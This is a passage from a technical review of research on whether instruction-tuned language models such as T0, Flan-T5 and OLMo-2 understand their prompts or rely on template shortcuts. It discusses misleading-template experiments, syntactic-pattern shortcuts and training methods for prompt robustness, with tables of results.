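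Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene, and that scores on ordinary pictures fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts there too. The models may instead have learned to reject whichever answer the most prominent feature suggests. That rule works on every misleading picture, including kinds not seen in training, but fails on ordinary pictures where the obvious answer is correct. The matched pictures without the misleading feature could help separate the two explanations. A model that learned to look at the whole scene should still do well on them after fine-tuning, while one that learned to reject the obvious answer should do worse.

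## T0 given irrelevant and misleading instructions

T0 never trained on NLI, so in a zero-shot test it could only learn from the prompt what to do with a premise and a hypothesis. If it does well because it understands the instruction, an instruction to do something else should lower its score. If the score hardly changes, T0 must be working out the task from something else, such as the presence of two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no". Shortcuts would then be a more plausible explanation for the score, because answering "yes" when two sentences share their words does not depend on any instruction.

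In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested T0 on RTE with irrelevant and misleading instructions. Webson had helped build T0.

### Templates for the wrong task

The researchers wrote more than 30 templates in five categories before evaluating any of them. T0 could use 27, because the others work only with models that fill a gap in the middle of a text.

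| Category | Text added to the sentence pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A description of NLI | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | A related task | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading | An unrelated task | {premise} Is this French? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | A sentence that describes no task | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? |
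| Null | Nothing | {premise} {hypothesis} |

In the main comparison, "yes" always meant entailment and "no" meant non-entailment. The researchers used rank classification, as in the original T0 tests. A separate experiment tried 13 sets of answer words.

For some templates, one can estimate how a model would score on NLI if it followed the instruction. One of the researchers labelled 30 RTE examples by hand and found 17 entailed pairs but only one paraphrase. Someone who followed the paraphrase instruction would answer "no" to the other 29 and agree with the NLI labels on 14 of the 30, or 47%. All of RTE's sentences are grammatical, so someone who judged grammar would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%.

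The estimate is harder to make for two templates about shared words, such as "Are there lots of similar words in". If entailed pairs in RTE share more words than other pairs, a model could follow that instruction exactly and still score above chance on NLI.

### Zero-shot results on RTE

The zero-shot scores of GPT-3 and the other models without instruction tuning were only slightly above chance, so they provide little evidence about instructions. The table gives mean accuracy for the three versions of T0, calculated from the score for each template.

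| Category (number of templates) | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | T0++, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive (10) | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading (5) | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
| Extremely misleading (5) | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant (5) | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Null (2) | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The smallest T0 did about as well with moderately or extremely misleading templates as with instructive ones. The full-sized T0 did clearly worse with extremely misleading and irrelevant templates, but Webson and Pavlick found no practical difference between its scores with instructive and moderately misleading ones. T0++ was the only model in the study that scored significantly higher with instructive templates than with every other category. The null row is the least reliable because its published scores for T0++ and the smallest T0 are identical to four digits, probably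 through a copying error.

"No practical difference" is a strong claim about the 4.7-point gap between T0's first two rows. With only ten templates in one category and five in the other, a significance test could easily miss a real effect of that size, and the researchers acknowledge that a non-significant result does not prove that two categories are equal. Still, T0 with moderately misleading templates kept about four-fifths of its lead over a program that always answers "yes".

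The averages also hide large differences within each category:

| Template | Category | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are we justified in saying that" | Instructive | 64.3 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| "Can that be paraphrased as" | Moderately misleading | 63.9 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| "Is this grammatically correct?" | Extremely misleading | 68.6 | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| "Is the sentiment positive?" | Extremely misleading | 64.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 |
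| "Is this French?" | Extremely misleading | 56.7 | 52.7 | 48.4 |
| A remark on Middle English inflections | Irrelevant | 67.5 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| A remark on single-family zoning | Irrelevant | 57.0 | 63.2 | 50.2 |

T0++ got one more item right with the question about grammar than with a proper NLI instruction. It cannot have been judging grammar, because that would have given 52.7%. T0 also trained on paraphrase identification, the task that the paraphrase template describes, yet it scored 72.6% with that template, when judging paraphrase carefully would give about 47%. But if T0 had learned from Quora Question Pairs to call two sentences paraphrases when they share most of their words, it could follow the instruction badly and still get many NLI labels right.

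T0++ may have followed the instruction in the question about French. Always answering "no" would give 47.3% on RTE, very close to the model's score of 48.4%. Guessing would give a similar result, so the accuracy alone does not show whether it followed the instruction.

The same ambiguity affects a smaller test on WSC, a coreference dataset. T0's mean accuracy was 62.1% with eight sensible questions about a pronoun and 62.0% with eight absurd ones, such as whether the pronoun married the person it might refer to. T0 scored exactly 63.46% with five of the absurd questions, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every item. If that answer was "no", it was a reasonable reply to the absurd questions, so the nearly equal averages are not evidence that T0 ignored them.

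### After a few training examples

Webson and Pavlick also trained models on between 4 and 256 RTE examples, written with one template at a time. After 16 examples, the full-sized T0 had a median accuracy of 79.4% with instructive templates, 79.4% with moderately misleading ones and 79.1% with irrelevant ones. Its base model, T5+LM, reached 66.8%, 59.6% and 64.3%. Multitask prompted training raised accuracy in all three categories, but it also removed the 7-point difference between instructive and moderately misleading templates. Webson and Pavlick therefore call T0 in some sense "too robust". The T0 paper presented low sensitivity to wording as a strength. That is true when the wordings mean the same thing, but these templates differ in meaning, so a model that follows instructions well should answer them differently.

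These results are weaker evidence about understanding than the zero-shot ones, because the training examples have NLI labels and training on them rewards a model for learning to ignore a misleading instruction. T5+LM's scores also varied widely, with an interquartile range of almost 15 points for instructive templates, so its 7-point difference is uncertain.

The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. The researchers compared "yes" and "no" with similar pairs ("agree" and "disagree"), arbitrary pairs ("cat" and "dog") and reversed pairs, in which "no" stands for entailment. With 32 training examples and the best instructive template, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small pretrained model, by 22.2 points. The smallest T0 learned much faster from a question about whether the paragraph starts with "the", answered "yes" or "no", than from a proper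 NLI question answered "cat" or "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning considerably compared with "yes" and "no".

Some of this is desirable in a model that knows what words mean, since "no" is a bad label for entailment. But a person who understands the NLI question should need only a few examples to learn that "cat" means "yes". The models seem to have relied heavily on an existing link between the word "yes" and a certain relation between two sentences.

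### Comparisons with people

T0's good performance with the wrong instructions has several possible explanations. It may recognise a pair of sentences and apply a default comparison, whatever the surrounding text. It may interpret a silly instruction charitably, as a person might, and do the task that makes most sense. Or it may understand instructions only partly, in which case training on more datasets could give it a full understanding.

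The charitable reading depends on how people respond to the same instructions, which the first study had assumed without testing. In 2021 the researchers found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% after reading a remark about Middle English inflections. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using 22 of the earlier templates and 597 responses from online workers. Each worker began with a single test item, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. The researchers chose easy sentence pairs, and for misleading templates they used only pairs where the answer to the stated question differed from the NLI answer.

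When the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about inflections, people scored 79% on natural language inference (NLI), T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%. People also did well with the other irrelevant sentences, apparently because NLI is the natural thing to do with a premise and a hypothesis when the prompt gives no usable instruction. High scores with irrelevant templates are therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand its instructions.

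With misleading templates, however, people mostly answered the question they were asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 (a later Google model trained on NLI) and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to give the NLI answer. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, though its results varied widely between templates. A charitable reading of the instructions can explain the results with irrelevant templates, but people did not read clear but unexpected instructions that way.

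In one of the clearest examples, people asked whether two sentences had the same meaning scored 0 on NLI, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%. Sentences with the same meaning always entail each other, so the paraphrase and NLI answers can differ only when the premise entails the hypothesis without being a paraphrase of it. The NLI answer was therefore "yes" on all five items. T0++ may have been doing NLI, but it would have scored the same if it was biased towards "yes" or tended to call similar sentences paraphrases.

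A small pilot with students shows that people, too, sometimes do NLI instead of the task they were given. One student who was asked whether sentences were grammatical found that nearly all of them were, and began treating whether the text supported the statement as part of grammar. T0++ behaves similarly with the grammar template, but it processes each item separately, so it cannot detect a pattern across items as the student did.

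The hypothesis that T0++ compares any two sentences it is given by default explains more of the evidence, but not all of it. Irrelevant text should then do little harm, but T0++ scored between 48% and 51% on RTE with three of the five irrelevant templates. People's scores varied far less from one irrelevant sentence to another.

The results also give some support to the idea that models learn more about instructions as they train on more datasets. The gap between instructive and irrelevant templates was 5 points for the smallest T0, 13 for the full-sized T0 and 25 for T0++. Model size accounts for the first increase, because both versions of T0 trained on the same mixture. The second increase came partly from better scores with proper instructions and partly from worse scores with irrelevant ones. T0++'s extra training on BoolQ may have made it rely more on a question following the passage,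 which would raise its scores with proper instructions and lower them when an irrelevant remark about zoning follows instead. Ordinary variation between training runs is another possible cause, since each model was trained only once.

Webson and Pavlick also considered the possibility that no model reasons about entailment at all, in which case even a perfectly understood instruction would make no difference. They thought this unlikely, partly because of preliminary results on HANS. They also rejected the possibility that models ignore templates completely, since some categories of template consistently gave better results than others. They left open whether a template changes which features of the sentences a model relies on.

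### Training without full instructions

Other researchers changed the instructions during training as well as at test time. A model that learns to use instructions should do worse if it is never given proper ones.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, using either the original task definitions or simplified ones. The simplified definitions listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were empty for tasks with free-form answers. Both kinds of training gave almost the same results on new tasks.

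Most of the early improvement came from learning the answer format. Training on one example per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and classification accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Choosing a permitted label at random scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models eventually learned more than the format, but they beat random guessing by much less than they beat the untrained model.

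The prompts in those experiments also contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task without any definition. Kung and Peng avoided this problem in a repeat with T0's own data. They trained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on prompts that contained only the labels for classification tasks and no instruction for other tasks. Its overall score was 60.69, against 61.93 with the original prompts. Unlike the version of FLAN trained without instructions, this model was trained and tested on the same form of prompt. The result fits the template tests, in which the smallest T0 hardly distinguished right from wrong instructions, but it does not cover the larger models, which did distinguish them.

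Answer format also affected earlier comparisons between models. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time and scored 34.0% on classification, below random guessing. When the researchers restricted it to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%, compared with 47.1% for a 770-million-parameter model trained on that collection. T0 was probably much larger than that model, but its 17-point gain shows how much a score can depend on answer format.

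In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the text of every definition in the same collection into eight types of information, such as descriptions of the input and explanations of the labels. They then retrained models with one type removed at a time. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on new classification tasks.

| Definition in training and testing | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
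|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without any information about labels | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Only task category, type of reasoning, domain and list of labels | 59.3 | 73.4 |

Information about labels mattered most, and without it both models did about as badly as with no definition. Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary, but this is truer of the smaller model, which improved without them, than of the larger one, which lost 6 points. Model size may also explain why their results differ from those of Kung and Peng, who ran most of their tests on the smaller size. Without explanations of the labels, Yin and colleagues' 770-million-parameter model lost 3 points and their larger one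 lost almost 10.

The last row could mean that models need only a few words about a task, or that they do not need to read sentences at all. The test tasks in these experiments came from the pool of training tasks, so the model had probably been trained on other tasks in the same category. A category name would then only have to identify a familiar kind of task, which is easier than describing a new one.

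Yin and colleagues also shortened the definitions automatically, deleting each phrase whose removal did not lower a trained model's score. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they deleted 59% of the words, and the average score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The remaining text was often ungrammatical. They chose what to delete using 100 labelled examples of each new task, so some of the gain comes from selecting a good prompt for that task. The result still shows that the model could do the task without most of its definition.

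Later models seem to use more of the instruction for some tasks. When Kung and Peng replaced full definitions with simplified ones, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on varied user-style instructions, lost 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 points on tasks with free-form answers. Classification labels reveal much of the task, but free-form tasks have no labels to narrow down what the answer should be.

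### Tests on newer models

Recent studies still find models that do a familiar task instead of the requested one. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against habits from training, reports that models often fail at requests such as avoiding bullet points. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models do significantly worse on multiple-choice questions when only the style of the option labels changes. It traces this bias to the base models, which suggests that instruction tuning did not remove it.

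Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, examined the effect of model size more directly. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, giving each question once with the usual instruction and once with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to a sum. To separate ability from obedience, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly under the usual instruction:

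failure rate = (correct answer given under both instructions) / (correct answer given under the usual instruction)

On RACE-M, a set of reading questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model had a failure rate of 95.72%, nearly always giving the right answer when told to give a wrong one. The largest model's rate was 4.15%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 79.75% for the smallest model to 0.53% for the largest. These questions have four options, so a model picking letters at random would fail about 25% of the time. The largest model must therefore have been using the instruction.

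Results on arithmetic were less regular. On MultiArith, the largest model solved 97.04% of the problems under the usual instruction, but when told to double the answer, it returned the original answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Medium-sized models were also the most sensitive to the wording of the conflicting instruction, so the ability to follow it did not appear suddenly as model size increased.

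Farajidizaji and Raina compared models from the same family, so size is a more likely explanation than it would be in a comparison of T0 with GPT-4. The conflict is also explicit in their instructions, whereas nothing in the template about French indicates that the model should do something other than NLI. Current models are familiar with all three tasks, so the experiment tests whether a model can override a habit when asked. NLI was a harder problem for T0, which had to learn from the instruction what the task was.

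## Shortcuts learned from the instruction templates

T0++ scored well on RTE even when the prompt was a question about grammar, so it was responding to something other than the prompt's literal meaning. Multitask prompted training may encourage this. Because each dataset usually has its own templates, the wording of a prompt can reveal the dataset, the subject and the kind of answer expected. A model can learn to rely on that wording instead of interpreting the instruction. This artifact appears only when researchers turn the original datasets into prompts and combine them.

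### Sentence patterns as clues to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to associate a subject with the grammar of the prompts about it. They worked with *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. Unlike the templates in T0's prompt collection, these have no slots to fill, so "sentence pattern" is a less confusing name. The definition comes from an earlier paper by Shaib and others, *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). Each token in a text is labelled with its part of speech, and a pattern is any sequence of these labels that occurs at least τ times, where τ depends on the size of the text. In that paper, they looked for sequences of four to eight labels.

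"Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. Shaib and colleagues use it to illustrate five kinds of prompt:

| Variant | Example | Sentence pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Same as in training | Same |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Changed |
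| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" cannot have got the answer from the question's meaning. It may have learned that this sentence pattern goes with questions about countries, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers also put Paris into a pattern associated with another subject. A model that had memorised the pair would still answer "France", while one that relied on the pattern would not.

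A pattern τ is a spurious clue to a subject d when it is much more common in that subject than in the data as a whole, or

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

The researchers built a training set in which this link was as strong as possible. It has 21,606 examples drawn from Wikipedia, covering 17 kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind has its own sentence pattern. The pattern for countries is "{SUBJ} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {OBJ}", and the model must supply {OBJ}. The patterns are all equally vague, so that a word like "located" could not reveal the kind of fact.

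### Results on the synthetic data

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly released family of language models, on this data. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions. "Own" means the prompt used the pattern for that kind of fact, and "other" means it used a pattern from a different kind.

| Variant | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
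|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the pattern came from another kind of fact. With antonyms and the right pattern, its score was still 0.90. Neither size nor instruction tuning removed the effect. The largest model lost slightly more than the smallest on exact wordings, and the base models lost 3 to 5 points more than the instruction-tuned ones.

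In this experiment, instruction tuning came first, followed by training on the synthetic data alone. The result is evidence that earlier training on many tasks does not protect a model from learning a shortcut in later, narrower training. It does not test the dilution claim, which would require mixing the synthetic facts with other data.

Part of the drop also came from the experiment's design. The training set has about two facts for each of its 10,225 subjects, and the wordings are so vague that the sentence pattern is often the best clue to which fact the model should give. In one case, the researchers put Catalonia into the pattern used for what type of thing a subject is. The model answered "province", which they marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". Given its training data, the model's answer was reasonable. The experiment shows that models can learn to infer the requested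 fact from a sentence pattern, but it doesn't show that they would follow the pattern when a clear question conflicted with it.

The antonym scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the antonym version of the country wording, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. "Lack" and "detachment" roughly cancel out, so the original answer still makes sense.

The low scores on the disfluent prompts suggest that the parts of speech alone are not enough to produce the right answer. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In the table, this is true of the antonym prompts but not the disfluent ones, on which the 7-billion-parameter model was right only 22% of the time. The antonym version of the country wording keeps "is", "to", "a"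 and "with" from the training sentence, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may have learned to recognise these small words as much as the pattern of parts of speech.

### Tests on models trained with Flan data

To look for the same effect outside the synthetic data, Shaib and colleagues used prompts from the Flan collection, part of which went into OLMo-2's instruction tuning. They could not assign patterns to subjects in advance, so they sorted prompts by the model's answers. A template counted as in-domain for an item if the model answered the item correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. They left out items that a model got right with every template. The table gives accuracy on Sentiment140, a set of tweets to label as positive, negative or neutral. Each cell lists the in-domain score first.

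| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The sorting method would produce a gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores in any model that is sensitive to wording, so OLMo-2's fall from 0.85 to 0.48 on synonyms may not have the same cause as the similar fall on the synthetic data. If a synonym prompt were so close to the original that a model nearly always gave the same answer to both, the in-domain score would be close to 1 and the cross-domain score close to 0, even if the failed templates were merely unclear.

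The in-domain scores for antonym and disfluent prompts are more informative, because both should be high if the model relies on the sentence pattern. OLMo-2 scored 0.46 on antonym prompts and 0.15 on disfluent ones. By the researchers' criteria, high scores on synonyms and low scores on these two variants suggest that the model links a subject with particular words, not with grammar. Either link would be a shortcut learned from the templates, but more varied grammar would address only the link with grammar.

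The results for the other models are mixed. Llama-4-Maverick did no worse on synonyms, and its score on paraphrases rose. Its in-domain scores are all multiples of one-sixth and its cross-domain scores multiples of one-ninth, so each score may be based on very few prompts. On E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, GPT-4o scored 0.89 in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts but 0.44 on synonyms. The high scores on nonsense are consistent with reliance on grammar, but a model that relies on grammar should also do well on synonyms.

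Llama-4-Maverick's scores on E-SNLI barely changed across domains, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. But the model scored 0.84 on synonyms, 0.53 on antonyms and 0.60 on disfluent prompts. If it had memorised the answers, it should have done equally well on all three, so it seems more likely that it used the meaning of the question. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 "speculative" because they could not confirm that either model had trained on Flan data.

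### Instructions that a model has not seen before

A simpler way to test whether a model depends on its training templates is to give it correct instructions in new words. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench. For each task, twelve students each wrote one instruction they would use themselves. The researchers compared these with instructions from each model's training collection that suited the same type of task. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from familiar to new instructions.

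| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Yes or no | Several categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

The overall falls in accuracy average 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues write in the text that accuracy fell by over five points on average, and by 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, but neither figure matches their table. A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* adds significance tests and reports that the overall fall was significant for every model except T0++.

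Almost all of T0++'s drop in accuracy came on yes-or-no tasks, where it fell from 66.1% to 54.7%, not far above guessing. This matters for T0's NLI results because many NLI templates ask for "yes" or "no". BigScience's contributors wrote the templates for both the training and held-out tasks, so T0's zero-shot tests used new tasks but a familiar style of instruction. Its scores might have been lower with instructions from outside the project.

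New instructions also made scores less predictable. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation across instructions on question answering rose from 1.8 points to 8.5. The score gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and adding examples to the prompt reduced it only slightly. Some of the gap may arise because the students' instructions are lower in quality and harder for any model to use. Training a second model on the students' instructions and testing it on both sets would help separate the effect of quality from that of familiarity.

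Another experiment suggests that having trained on an instruction can matter more than whether it fits the task. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. In one case, the task was to identify the language of a news commentary, and the wrong instruction asked for the category that four words belong to. The researchers chose wrong instructions that called for the same form of answer, and their scoring compared only the permitted answers, so answers in the wrong form do not explain the lower scores with new instructions. Webson and Pavlick had already found that T0 tolerates instructions with the wrong meaning.

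### Adding variety to the wording

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each subject, but according to Zewe, they did not test this or any other remedy. Greater variety might not be enough, because a subject can have many syntactic patterns and still be identifiable from one of them.

If the 17 kinds of fact in the synthetic data are equally common and each has a single pattern of its own, P(τ | d) is 1 and P(τ) is 1/17, so each pattern is 17 times as common within its own kind of fact as in the data overall. If each kind instead has ten patterns that no other kind uses, P(τ | d) is 1/10 and P(τ) is 1/170, and the ratio is still 17. A model would have more patterns to learn and fewer examples of each, which could weaken the shortcut, but each pattern would still identify the kind of fact with certainty. If all 17 kinds shared the same ten patterns, the ratio would fall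 to 1 and the pattern would give no information about the kind of fact.

Prompt collections like T0's mostly add more dataset-specific templates. T0's scores were usually higher and less variable with more prompts per dataset, but adding dataset-specific templates does not stop the model from recognising the dataset.

Training on a single template does not always teach models a shortcut. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw samples from probability distributions described in the prompt. Every training prompt used the same template, yet the models also improved on reworded prompts, and they varied less across wordings than before training. The wording was the same whatever the right answer, so the models could not use it to predict the answer. The data of Shaib and colleagues differed in that the wording varied with the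 kind of answer.

Developers of recent models also vary the wording of instructions. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes generating interchangeable instructions for the training data of Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model, with varied tone, length and position in the prompt. Of the training prompts, 25% had standard wording and 75% had varied wording. Scores for early versions of the Nemotron models had varied by up to 15 points between wordings of the same questions. The new training roughly halved this variation, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Because the added instructions were interchangeable across problems, they should also be less likely to reveal where a problem came from.

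### Training for the same answer to equivalent instructions

Sun and colleagues tried a remedy that directly trains a model to treat equivalent instructions alike. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the training collections, then added a *soft prompt*, a set of trainable vectors placed before the input. They trained only the soft prompt and kept the rest of the model fixed. To the usual loss for correct answers, they added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities for the original instruction and for its paraphrase. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

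With this training, Alpaca's accuracy on new instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6% on BIG-bench and from 39.7% to 41.8% on MMLU. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 gained less, rising from 51.9% to 53.7% on BIG-bench and from 47.5% to 47.9% on MMLU. Scores on familiar instructions hardly changed, so the BIG-bench gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5.

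Most of the gain came from the penalty. Training a soft prompt on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised Alpaca's BIG-bench score on new instructions by only 0.1 points. Training all of Flan-T5's parameters on the paraphrases lowered its score on new instructions from 51.9% to 42.3%. Sun and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's internal representations of familiar and new instructions. The average distance shrank in three of four groups of tasks, with the largest decrease in the yes-or-no tasks, where accuracy also improved most.

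### Training T0 to agree with itself

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, applied a similar idea to T0 without using any correct answers. Their method, *swarm distillation*, needs only unlabelled items from a task and several prompts for it. For each item x, they pick two prompts, let the model answer with the first, and train it to give the same answer with the second:

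loss = −log p(ŷ | x, prompt j), where ŷ is drawn from the model's answers under prompt i

Across many random pairs, each prompt provides targets for the others. The obvious danger is that the model could agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every item. To reduce this risk, Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. They also monitored Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

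κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of prompt pairs that give the same answer to an item, averaged over items. Pₑ is the proportion expected if the answers to each prompt were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. For example, if a model divides its answers evenly between "yes" and "no" and prompt pairs give the same answer 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If it later answers "yes" 95% of the time, Pₑ rises to 0.905, and even 92% agreement gives a κ of only 0.16. The researchers kept the version of the model from just before κ began to fall steadily.

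Swarm distillation raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 on nine of its 11 held-out datasets. This count includes Story Cloze, which has no training split, so the researchers trained on its test inputs. The table gives the accuracy on six of the datasets, calculated from the model's probabilities averaged across all prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | κ before | κ after |
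|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6 | 75.2 | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| HellaSwag | 27.8 | 34.2 | 0.164 | 0.402 |
| WiC | 50.3 | 55.4 | 0.398 | 0.517 |
| ANLI round 1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 0.221 | 0.145 |
| CB | 46.4 | 47.6 | 0.440 | 0.254 |
| WSC | 69.2 | 58.3 | 0.255 | 0.462 |

Agreement among the model's answers rose on eight of the 11 datasets, but it did not track accuracy closely. On RTE, accuracy rose by 10.6 points while agreement barely changed, and on the first round of ANLI, accuracy rose while agreement fell. On WSC, agreement rose sharply but accuracy fell sharply. Zhou and colleagues attribute this result to stopping training at the wrong point, because accuracy had improved earlier.

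The researchers tuned the training settings on labelled validation data from RTE, the dataset with the largest gain. Some of the other gains did not require agreement between prompts. When the researchers trained each prompt only on its own answers, HellaSwag accuracy still rose to 32.5%, a gain about three-quarters as large as with the full method. For the 11-billion-parameter T0, the method raised accuracy on all four datasets they tried, from 34.4% to 45.0% on HellaSwag for example, though they ran it only once.

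The method's performance levelled off at about four prompts, and ten unlabelled items were enough for large gains on two datasets. Training on unlabelled MNLI items raised RTE accuracy to 75.5%, about as high as training on RTE's own items did.

The loss contains no information about which answer is correct. If T0 answered "yes" to sentence pairs with the same words under most prompts, swarm distillation would tend to spread that answer to the remaining prompts. This risk would be greater if the unlabelled data were biased. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement, which would not reveal this problem, but testing the model on HANS before and after swarm distillation would.

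### A comparison on T0's tasks

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several remedies on newer models, using a version of T0's setup with 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets from unseen tasks. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and scored answers with ROUGE-L.

Training on several templates per dataset generally worked better than training on one. It helped the small models most, especially when each training batch used a single template. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the average score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. But several of the multi-template methods lowered that score for Llama 3.1 8B. With every method, a large gap of 40 to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates.

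Sadrieh and Štefánik found that adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs usually did no better than training on varied templates. The penalty made the two Llama models more consistent on items from the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on unseen tasks. A second penalty, which pulls together a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts, also mostly failed to help. They tested only one method of each type, and did not test the methods of Sun and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues. Swarm distillation may avoid the problem with unseen tasks because it trains on unlabelled items from the new task, but for the same reason it cannot prepare a model for a task in advance.

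Sadrieh's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) examined why varied templates don't help more. During training, different wordings of the same item pushed 57% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions, and averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's method finds the dominant direction for each parameter and averages only the updates that agree with it. If three wordings gave updates of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average would be about 1.3, while this method would give 2.5. When all parameters were trained, the method nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual items, with little loss of accuracy.

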